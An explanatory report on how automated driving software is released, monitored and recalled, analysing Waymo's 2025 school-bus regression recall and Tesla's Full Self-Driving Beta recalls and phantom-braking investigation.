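# Safety regressions and recalls caused by automated driving software updates

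## How driving software is released, monitored and recalled

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving, with no human driver. In practice, an ADS works only within set limits of place, road type, speed and weather, which engineers call its operating domain. Both ideas appear in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Tesla's consumer Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance product, not an ADS. It steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and take over when it errs.

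Both kinds of product change after they reach the road. A company can replace a car's driving software overnight with a new numbered or dated version, called a release, while a part such as a brake hose stays the same for years. A robotaxi may therefore drive differently in November than an identical-looking one did in July.

### The parts of a driving system

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, serves as the example here because it has published a fairly detailed account of its system. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar maps the scene in three dimensions by measuring distance with laser light, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Perception software combines these signals into a picture of the objects around the car. Prediction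 software estimates where each object will go next, and planning software uses those estimates to propose a path, or trajectory, for the car.

Waymo also feeds a detailed map into the same chain as a prior expectation of the road, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new or moving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a slower model that combines vision and language to handle rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, this model can signal that the car should take another route. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

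Fault checks and backup systems deal with broken equipment, but they don't help much when software runs as written and drives badly. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, described duplicate steering and braking actuators, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. A car with a minor fault might drive to a side street and park, while one with a total failure brakes where it is.

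In remote assistance, an employee elsewhere gives the car information or direction when the software cannot resolve a scene alone. At Waymo, that employee does not steer, and the automated driving system (ADS) still performs the entire driving task.

Each part uses the output of the part before it, so a change in one can alter the behaviour of another. For example, a planner might slow the car whenever the predicted chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road exceeds 10 per cent. If engineers retrain the prediction model, the new version might be more accurate overall but give slightly lower probabilities, so that a pedestrian previously rated at 12 per cent is now rated at 8. The car would then no longer slow, even though the planner is unchanged. A test of the prediction model alone would show an improvement. To address this type of problem, Webb and colleagues recommended System-Theoretic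 Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for accidents arising from "non-obvious component interactions" as well as from failed components.

Driving software is also becoming harder to divide into separate parts. Waymo has replaced many small modules with fewer, larger models and trains their components together, though it keeps explicit records of objects and road layout that its checks can use. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that some competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" model, which takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. Waymo calls that approach a black box and has a commercial reason to do so, but the practical difficulty is real. Without a separate prediction step, nobody can trace a failure to a change in that step, and a round of retraining could shift any behaviour.

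### From a software change to the whole fleet

Waymo often begins a new release with examples of poor driving by its cars. An automated reviewer called the Critic finds these in driving logs. The company generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. In closed-loop simulation, other vehicles react to what the car does. They do not react in a replayed recording, so a swerve into another driver's way can look harmless. Waymo also tests on closed courses and public roads, partly to check that the simulator resembles real conditions.

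Waymo applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out the review's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They all work for Waymo, so their paper describes how the process should run and does not provide an outside audit of how it runs in practice.

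The criterion that most directly checks for regressions compares the predicted collision rate of a candidate release with the rates of earlier releases. Regressions are failures that a new release introduces in situations the previous one handled acceptably. The prediction combines data on collisions and near-collisions from tests and past driving with simulations of how those events might have gone. For another criterion, engineers test the software in conflicts that other road users start and compare the outcomes with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Compliance with traffic rules is scored separately, per mile or per encounter.

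A regression could still get through. The collision-avoidance test grades scenarios in groups, so a release can do worse in one scenario and still pass because it did well in the others. A new traffic violation that causes no collision may barely change a collision rate. The rule-compliance tests would then have to catch it, which they can do only if someone included that situation. Favarò and colleagues accept that no single method covers everything, which is why there are twelve. They did not include the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how large a decline in one situation Waymo would tolerate.

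In a staged release, some cars get the approved software first and the rest follow, which gives engineers a chance to notice a fault while part of the fleet still runs the old version. Waymo took 23 days, from 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024, to roll out a fix for cars that had misjudged a towed pickup truck, according to the company's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The rollout of a release that reduced collisions with gates and chains took seven weeks in late 2024. Staged release makes incidents harder to reconstruct, because two identical cars on the same street may run different software during a rollout, and a particular car may receive a release after its release date.

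After release, the company monitors the software through driving logs and reports from riders, employees and the public. People outside the company sometimes first learn of a problem from a news video. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events and can order a hotfix, a correction sent out ahead of the normal schedule. A Safety Board of senior executives makes larger decisions, including recalls.

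Sometimes the quickest safe response to a software flaw is to stop driving on certain roads. In May 2026, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes, the committee restricted freeway driving, and Waymo began installing corrected software four weeks later, on 16 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Narrowing the operating domain in this way can reduce the danger until the software is corrected.

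### What a US recall involves

US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of any safety-related defect that carries an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, even if the defect has not caused a crash. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, no set number of complaints triggers an investigation, and the agency weighs how often a problem seems to occur and how severe it could be. A recall of driverless cars can apply to the software itself.

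The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the federal rule that governs it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the manufacturer to identify the affected products and how they differ from similar ones outside the recall, estimate what share has the defect, describe the defect, its risk and the remedy, and give a chronology of the events that led to the recall decision. The manufacturer must file within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that a safety defect exists, which may be long after the first incident.

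Waymo's Safety Board decided on the freeway recall on 8 June 2026, and NHTSA (2026) dated the company's report 12 June. A first report may be incomplete, and manufacturers amend it as they learn more. The freeway report of 2 July includes repair dates that fall after Waymo's first filing.

With an ordinary defect, the notice comes before the repair because the owner has to bring the car in. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them itself, so it can fix the software before deciding on a recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on gates and chains, shows that the whole fleet had been updated by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the recall decision on 1 May 2025. The company wrote that it acted "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". It said the notice for the towed-truck recall served to inform the public of an update already under way.

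A company can also recall software before it has a final remedy. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive its vehicles onto flooded roads, with only tighter weather limits and altered maps in place as an interim remedy. In its reply letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

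In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA examines whether a safety defect may exist and how far it extends. The agency opened one on Waymo in May 2024, citing collisions with gates and chains among other objects, and ten days later sent an information request that listed seven such events. According to older NHTSA slides, most investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation, which ends in a recall, a closure or an upgrade to an engineering analysis, a longer technical study.

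In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate or the recall covered enough vehicles. Ford recalled certain Maverick pickups in 2024 to update their software because the rear-view camera image could freeze. Five owners then complained of frozen images after the repair, and NHTSA opened a recall query in October 2026. The agency aims to finish either type of investigation within eight months. Opening one is not a finding against the manufacturer.

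### What a recall does not prove

A software recall does not necessarily take cars off the road, though readers often assume it does. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, but it had already updated all of them by 17 November. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the recall "ultimately removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road", but that figure counts the vehicles with the affected software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) noted that the company had declined to suspend service in school districts. Where cars did stop using some roads, as with the freeways in 2026, the company had imposed the limit before it decided on the recall.

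A recall can cover many systems even when few failures have occurred. The gates-and-chains recall covered 1,212 systems and listed 100 per cent of them as defective because they all ran the same software. Its chronology lists 16 collisions and no injuries, and the freeway filing lists no collisions.

A recall also does not establish that an update caused the defect. The gates-and-chains filing covers software from 17 March 2022 to November 2024 and does not attribute the defect to a particular release. The freeway filing and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on floods, give the same start date. Three unrelated flaws are unlikely to have arisen on one day, so the date is poor evidence of when any of them began. It more probably marks the start of a product generation.

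Manufacturers write these reports and choose which events to describe and in how much detail. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank in the flood and freeway filings and marked "NR" (not reported) in the filing on gates and chains. These omissions are partly defensible because the rule's central requirements are a description, a risk assessment and a chronology, and it does not separately require a root cause. Some reports include useful explanations elsewhere. Waymo left the cause field empty in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), but wrote elsewhere in the report that its cars began to move off too early around stopped school buses after the software release of 20 August 2025.

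### Three questions about any failure

A failure is a regression if a new release created it, meaning that the previous version handled the same situation acceptably. The best evidence is a direct comparison of the two versions in that situation, but usually only the company can make it, so outsiders have to work from dates. Events that begin soon after a release suggest a regression, especially if the cars had met the situation many times before without trouble. A failure is still a regression if it comes from a weak old rule that caused no harm until the new release began to trigger it.

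A rise in reports after a software update may come from a latent flaw, a weakness present through many releases that appears only in certain situations. Opening freeways to driverless cars can expose such a flaw without any change to the code, and so can driving more miles. Through September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver. By October 2025 they were driving about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A flaw that causes one bad event per million miles would have had roughly a 7 per cent chance of appearing at all in the driverless miles up to 2020. At the 2025 pace, the same flaw in unchanged software would cause about two events a week. A rise in reports after an update therefore proves little until someone divides the reports by miles driven or, better, by the number of times the cars met the situation.

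A failure helps show whether a fix held only if it happened after the car involved received the fix. Such a failure may mean that the fix did not correct the intended fault, that a second fault causes the same behaviour, or that a later release undid the fix. Companies do not always promise that an update will eliminate a problem. Waymo wrote that its update on gates and chains "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. One more collision would be consistent with that claim, but continued collisions at the old rate would not.

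## Waymo's August 2025 release and stopped school buses

Recall 25E-084 covers the clearest documented regression in a driverless fleet and applied to the software in 3,067 Waymo robotaxis. Waymo identified both the release that triggered the failure and the part of the software that had changed. The release dates from 20 August 2025, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. Cars running it could slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the driver's side) was still out.

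Most of the known violations took place in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for any bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, regardless of their direction or the lane layout, according to the City of Austin's *Mobility Matters*. The school district's transport director complained that Waymo's cars treated a bus like a stop sign, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported. A driver who has stopped at a stop sign can go once the way is clear, but a driver who has stopped for a school bus must wait for as long as the children take, even if the road is clear.

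### How a new prediction set off an old rule

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. For example, if a robotaxi has stopped where a city bus needs to pull out, it should move out of the way. Waymo wrote that this feature was in the software before August and that the failure appeared only with the new release.

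The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car would correctly yield to a school bus that was loading children, but while it was yielding, the new predictions sometimes led the software to determine that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on to get out of the way, past a bus that still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

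The filing does not describe what was wrong with the new predictions, and the errors may have been small. A school bus often leaves a stop within a minute, so a prediction that it is about to move could be correct, or only a few seconds early, and passing the bus would still not be allowed.

This helps explain why each part could seem sound when engineers test it alone. A prediction model that expected school buses to leave slightly too soon could still predict traffic as a whole better than its predecessor. Engineers would test the older feature by putting a car in a bus's way and checking that the car moved, and the feature would pass both before and after August. The failure appears only when someone tests the complete release with the car in front of a school bus that has its signals on, in a position where the software classifies the car as an obstruction, and the test runs until the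 car sets off again.

The failure was also rare. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). He was defending the company, but even if the true number was much lower, a fault that led to one or two citations a week could easily be absent from a test set with a few dozen bus stops. The fault caused no collisions, so Waymo's check on collision rates could also have missed it.

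*SafePlanner* (2026), a paper on testing the planning part of driving software, documents a similar conflict in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it. At a stop sign, the software ignores the wall once the car may go, but only while it classifies the situation as a stop-sign scene. In one scenario, the software chose a new route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. It then classified the scene as ordinary lane-following, in which nothing clears the wall, so the car stayed there permanently. In both this case and Waymo's, where the car left too soon, two functions that made sense separately gave the wrong result together.

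With Waymo's remedial update, a car no longer prioritizes making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The filing does not mention a return to the old prediction method, so Waymo's engineers seem to have fixed the old rule and kept the new predictions. This was probably better than reverting the predictions, because any later change to them could have triggered the same rule again.

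On Waymo's account, then, the August release caused a regression by triggering a latent flaw, the missing order of priority.

The remedy also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not specify. Even a sharp drop in violations would therefore not show how much of it was due to the change of priority. The extra changes suggest that the engineers had found more than one thing to improve.

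### From the first known event to the recall

The first event that Waymo traced to the defect happened on 22 September, about a week after the broad deployment. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus folded its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring but connected it with the defect only later. Nobody issued a citation.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses with the stop arm out more often. They found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, the Field Safety Committee decided to deploy it as a hotfix. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event, and for most of that time the faulty release was on the road during school hours.

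Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It acknowledged that passing a bus may carry more risk than staying still, but added that the sensors which detect people kept working throughout. Working sensors address only part of the danger, because they cannot detect a child who is hidden behind the bus and about to step into the road.

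Cameras on Austin school buses recorded the incidents. On 14 November, a Waymo car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo said that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a child can be out of the car's path but still on the road, though the law protects children until they finish crossing.

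By then the district had been writing to the company for two weeks. On 29 October its lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. On 5 November, the day the first cars received the hotfix, Waymo replied that it had made certain software updates. Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, reported five violations since that reply. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours each morning and each afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

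Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. The latest violation in the district's videos dates from 14 November, three days before the rollout finished, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. Violations after 17 November are a better test, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that there were enough of them for NHTSA to open a recall query. The district's frustration is still understandable, because Waymo's letter apparently gave the impression that the problem was over when most cars were probably still waiting for the update.

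Waymo refused to suspend service at those hours and disagreed with the district about the risk, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked the company in the 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had a suitable software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it.

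Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The company announced a "voluntary" recall on 5 December. Waymo's chronology leaves out both NHTSA's investigation and the district's letters, which gives the impression that the company monitored, diagnosed and repaired the problem on its own. Topka's question may well have prompted the recall, but it cannot have prompted the repair, because Waymo had finished installing the hotfix a week before her email.

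### The Atlanta incident

NHTSA's investigation began with a video, shown in September by the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV, of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). On 17 October the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, of how Waymo's system behaves around stopped school buses and whether it can follow the related traffic laws.

The incident took place on 22 September. According to NHTSA, the bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended. The crossing control arm is a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk well ahead of the bus, where the driver can see them. The Waymo car, with no safety operator inside, came from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, turned further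 left and drove away along the other side of the bus. It passed the crossing control arm, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

Waymo gave a different account of what the car could detect. A spokesperson said in TechInformed's *U.S. opens probe after Waymo driverless car passes stopped school bus* that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car. The company also said the car had kept a safe distance from the children.

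The car's position makes this plausible for the moment it set off. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, and a school bus's red lights face forwards and backwards, so both might have been hard to see from a car at right angles to the bus. But the students were getting off on the side the car approached from, and the crossing arm was out. A careful human driver would have taken those as reasons to wait, even if the lights weren't visible.

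The explanation accounts less well for the rest of the manoeuvre. The bus's front lights came into view as the car crossed in front of it, and the car then passed right beside the stop arm. But the serious mistake was leaving the driveway. Once the car was in front of the bus, stopping would have left it in the road where children might cross, so continuing may have been the safer of two bad options.

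It is unclear whether the recall covers the incident that started the federal investigation. Waymo's first known event happened on the same day, 22 September, but the descriptions differ. In Waymo's filing, a car slowed to 5 mph and the company discovered the event through its own monitoring. In NHTSA's account, the car stopped and the agency learned of the incident from the media. These could be the same event, since the car could have slowed to 5 mph before stopping, and Waymo could have found the event before a television station did. They could also be separate events, in which case the incident that started the investigation is missing from the recall's chronology.

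Hidden signals and the mistaken judgement that the car was blocking the bus could also have combined to cause the error. If the software did not detect the signals, it would have been less likely to keep the car stopped, and more likely to move it after determining that it was in the bus's way. No published evidence shows that this happened in Atlanta, but the remedy might not prevent it. The corrected software keeps the car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm only when it detects one of them, so a car that detects neither could repeat the Atlanta mistake.

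The spokesperson's statement is another hint that there was more than one problem. In response to the new investigation, Waymo said that it had already made updates to improve its cars' performance and planned more. The recall filing lists no update for school buses before the hotfix of 5 November, so the earlier updates may have dealt with something else, such as the view from a driveway.

### Violations that the release may not explain

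The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to review its own recordings. An official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported the Waymo cars. The district had fitted stop-arm cameras to all its buses in 2016, so it had footage from before anyone was looking for robotaxis. The Austin count is therefore more useful than a tally of news reports, which tends to grow when a subject is in the news.

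The August release does not easily explain all of the violations, because some were reported before most cars had it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* says the district's 19 videos cover the period from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. NewsNation reported violations from the first week of classes. The release dates from 20 August and did not reach most cars until mid-September. A few cars may have received it early, but Waymo put the first known event on 22 September, even though the district mails its citations to the company. By Waymo's account, then, the earlier violations had some other cause.

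Even if all 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the defect came from Austin, that would still leave seven of the district's 19 violations unaccounted for. (The district had also counted 12 violations by late October, but the match is a coincidence, because its count began in August and Waymo's 12 citations run into November.) In Atlanta, the school system had reported six passings since May 2025, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). That count starts about three months before the release.

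The videos also show more than one kind of mistake. Some cars stopped for a few seconds and then steered around the bus, which closely matches the recall's description of cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then proceeded. Others did not stop at all, or drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second. The recall could cover a car that only slowed down, as in Waymo's first known event, but a car that never reacted to the bus must have failed in some other way. For example, the software may have recognised the bus or its signals too late. Waymo said only that the software issue had "contributed" to the incidents.

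Human error can also cause a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

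Waymo's filing is consistent with a mixture of causes. Its engineers found the defect while studying "increased rates" of passing, so some vehicles may have passed stopped school buses before the release. The filing gives neither the old rate nor the new one, and does not specify whether Waymo measured them per mile, per week or per encounter with a bus. Robotaxis meet few school buses in July, so the number of passings would probably have gone up when classes resumed in Austin on 19 August even if Waymo had left its software alone. Without a rate per encounter, outsiders cannot tell how much of the autumn's rise came from the release and how much from the return of the buses.

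For the same reason, the dates alone are weak evidence of a regression. The case for one depends on the mechanism that Waymo's engineers identified. Their explanation deserves considerable weight because the company was admitting that its own update had made its cars break the law. But Waymo also had something to gain from this account, since a defect that began with one release and ended with another is easier to explain to a regulator than a longer-standing weakness around school buses.

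Waymo said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations are a tiny fraction of that, but its cars are also a small part of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison requires the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus, which the recall report also does not give.

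On 3 December, NHTSA used its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to ask how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. For every incident in the previous three years, it requested the exact software version and details of any role remote assistance had played. It also requested every related design change since March 2020, and video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Investigators could use these records to calculate violations per encounter before and after the August release. They could also check whether the car in each incident had moved off because the software determined that the car was blocking the bus.

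## Tesla releases that led to recalls

In October 2021 Tesla withdrew Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, a faulty early-access version of its driver assistance software. It found the cause of the fault and began installing a corrected version in less than two days. The faulty release ran on about 11,700 customers' cars, whose drivers could feel the fault and override it. Tesla's next two recalls of Full Self-Driving Beta concerned behaviour that had been present in cars on the road for much longer. Tesla's removal of radar, also in 2021, drew far more complaints than the three recalls combined but never led to a recall.

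### False braking in version 10.3

Tesla's driving software ran on two chips. To save power, one of them slept when a parked car was in Sentry Mode, which uses the cameras to watch for intruders, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready for its owner to call it. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the new release disrupted communication between the chips as the car woke up. The video neural networks on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently than they should have. They could estimate a negative velocity for other vehicles, which set off false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

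Tesla did not explain how uneven processing led to negative velocities. A plausible reason is that software estimates speed partly from how far an object moves between video frames, so an error in the frames' timing causes an error in the speed. A negative velocity presumably meant that the other vehicle seemed to be moving towards the Tesla. For example, a Tesla following 40 metres behind another car at the same speed has no reason to brake. But if its software calculates that the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, it will predict a collision in two seconds and brake hard. Some drivers had constant emergency braking even at a safe following distance, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update Causes Braking*.

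Tesla's chronology gives times of day, though not exact hours:

| October 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23, late | Tesla released firmware 2021.36.5.2 to early-access customers. |
| Sunday 24, morning | Customers began to report false warnings and braking. |
| Sunday 24, within hours | Tesla cancelled installations that were still pending. In affected cars it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. |
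| Sunday 24, evening | Engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, had found its cause and had written version 2021.36.5.3. |
| Sunday night to Monday morning | Test teams tried to produce the fault in the new version and could not. |
| Monday 25, morning | Tesla began installing the new version and switched the safety features back on in cars that had it. |
| Tuesday 26 | Tesla decided on a recall. |

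The overnight gap between the release and the reports is consistent with this cause, since owners probably left many of the cars parked that night and woke them on Sunday morning. Engineers who drove a test car all day without parking it in either mode might never have seen the fault. Tesla may have missed it for this reason, but the company did not describe its pre-release tests.

Tesla received 39 customer reports over the Sunday and Monday and knew of no crashes or injuries. The reports are a poor measure of how many cars malfunctioned, because some owners did not drive that day and others probably took over without reporting it. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 vehicles, all but 17 of which already had the correction. In its amended filing, on 22 December, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and reported that all had been corrected by 12 November.

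### The rolling stop

Recall 22V-037, three months later, covered a feature that worked as Tesla had designed it. The "rolling stop", introduced in a release of 20 October 2020, let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The function had to be on in the car's settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

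These rules are more careful than the ones many human drivers follow, but most of them depend on the car's perception. A full stop gives a driver or a camera extra time to notice a cyclist missed on the approach. With a rolling stop, the car lost that time whenever the software detected nobody, including when it had missed someone.

The recall is poor evidence of a regression because Tesla intended the behaviour that the release introduced. The software would have passed every test against its specification, so only someone who questioned the specification could have caught the problem. Owners were unlikely to catch it either. After 15 months, Tesla had no record of related field reports, warranty claims or collisions, and at least some owners probably saw the function as a convenience, since it worked only when the settings allowed it.

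NHTSA questioned the "rolling stop" function and met Tesla about it on 10 and 19 January 2022. Tesla decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, says that the company "proactively issued a recall", which overstates Tesla's initiative given those meetings. Tesla planned to disable the function in 53,822 cars with a release due in early February, and to leave it disabled in later releases.

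### The February 2023 recall

A year later, recall 23V-085 covered 362,758 cars, nearly seven times as many, because Tesla had given Full Self-Driving Beta to many more customers. It applied to every version of the software up to the remedy. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which the car might break traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in:

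- driving or turning through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while and will soon turn red
- how long the car seemed to stay still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection
- adjusting its speed where the limit changes, based on the signs it detected or on the driver's chosen speed offset
- changing lanes out of certain turn-only lanes in order to continue straight on.

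Tesla described the stop sign problem in terms of "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", which makes it sound like a problem of appearances. Fortune (2023) quoted NHTSA's more direct warning that the software "may cause crashes" and listed "not coming to a complete stop" among its examples.

That cars were still failing to stop in 2023 does not necessarily mean the rolling-stop remedy failed. There is no indication in either filing that Tesla had turned the old function back on. The car could have stopped too briefly for another reason, such as the way the software judged when an intersection was clear. Removing the rolling-stop function did not establish how well the rest of the software behaved at stop signs.

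NHTSA raised its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked Tesla to file a recall. After many meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths, but had found 18 warranty claims that might be related. The earliest claim was from May 2019, about 17 months before the release named in the rolling-stop recall, so it may concern an older feature.

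Tesla said little about what the update would change. It promised to "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers" in the four situations, but gave no version number and marked the cause of the defect as not reported. This makes the remedy very hard for outsiders to check. For version 10.3, engineers could try to trigger the fault in the corrected software, but how late a car may enter on a yellow light, or how long it should wait at an empty intersection, is a matter of degree. An update could improve both on average and still leave the car driving badly at some intersections.

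The filing also doesn't identify a release that made any of the four behaviours worse. The four look like weaknesses in the software's general approach to driving, but ruling out a regression in any of them would require comparing versions.

### Radar and braking without cause

Tesla began removing the front radar from new cars in May 2021 and relied on cameras instead, as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) recounted. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reported that an update also switched off the radar in existing Teslas that had one.

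Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than useful signal. His argument has some merit, because radar can return a strong echo from a metal sign or bridge above the road. If the cameras disagree and the software relies on the radar, the car may brake for no reason. If Musk was right, removing radar should have reduced unexplained braking.

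The argument for keeping radar is that it measures distance and speed directly and is unaffected by shadows, so it can correct a camera that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Electrek, whose coverage strongly criticizes the decision to remove radar, reported that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of it. Musk conceded in messages to Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time.

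Complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply with nothing in its way, later rose steeply. According to Drive Tesla Canada, NHTSA received 107 complaints between November 2021 and January 2022 (about 36 a month), compared with 34 in the previous 22 months (about 1.5 a month). NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE22-002 on 16 February 2022. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints over nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By 4 May the agency had 758 complaints, according to its letter to Tesla that day (NHTSA, 2022).

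The timing makes this weaker evidence against the camera-only system than it seems. The 22 months with fewer complaints run to the end of October 2021, so they include about the first five months after Tesla began removing radar. Complaints rose sharply in November. Part of the delay could be the time new cars took to reach customers, but a software release in the autumn could also have caused or worsened the braking.

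Another possible reason for the complaints is publicity. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, noted that complaints coincided with the version 10.3 recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports. Version 10.3 can explain very few of them, because it was on a small number of cars for a couple of days and falsely triggered emergency braking, which is separate from the cruise control and steering features that NHTSA was investigating. But the recall may have made other owners aware that they could report unexplained braking. *The Washington Post* also ran a widely read story on phantom braking in February 2022, shortly before NHTSA opened the investigation (Electrek, 2022).

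Complaint numbers can be a poor guide to how the cars are behaving. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates intended to reduce unexpected slowing. Even so, the number of complaints NHTSA had received more than doubled in the 11 weeks after the investigation opened. The updates may have failed, but many owners were probably reporting braking that had happened months earlier, after learning of the investigation.

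The totals also depend on which complaints the agency counts. The closing document lists 314 complaints at the opening of the investigation, 40 fewer than the agency announced at the time. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) omits several complaints from the original list, apparently because investigators removed some that did not fit. Their final count was 1,182. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, which suggests that most drivers who reported a problem never wrote to NHTSA.

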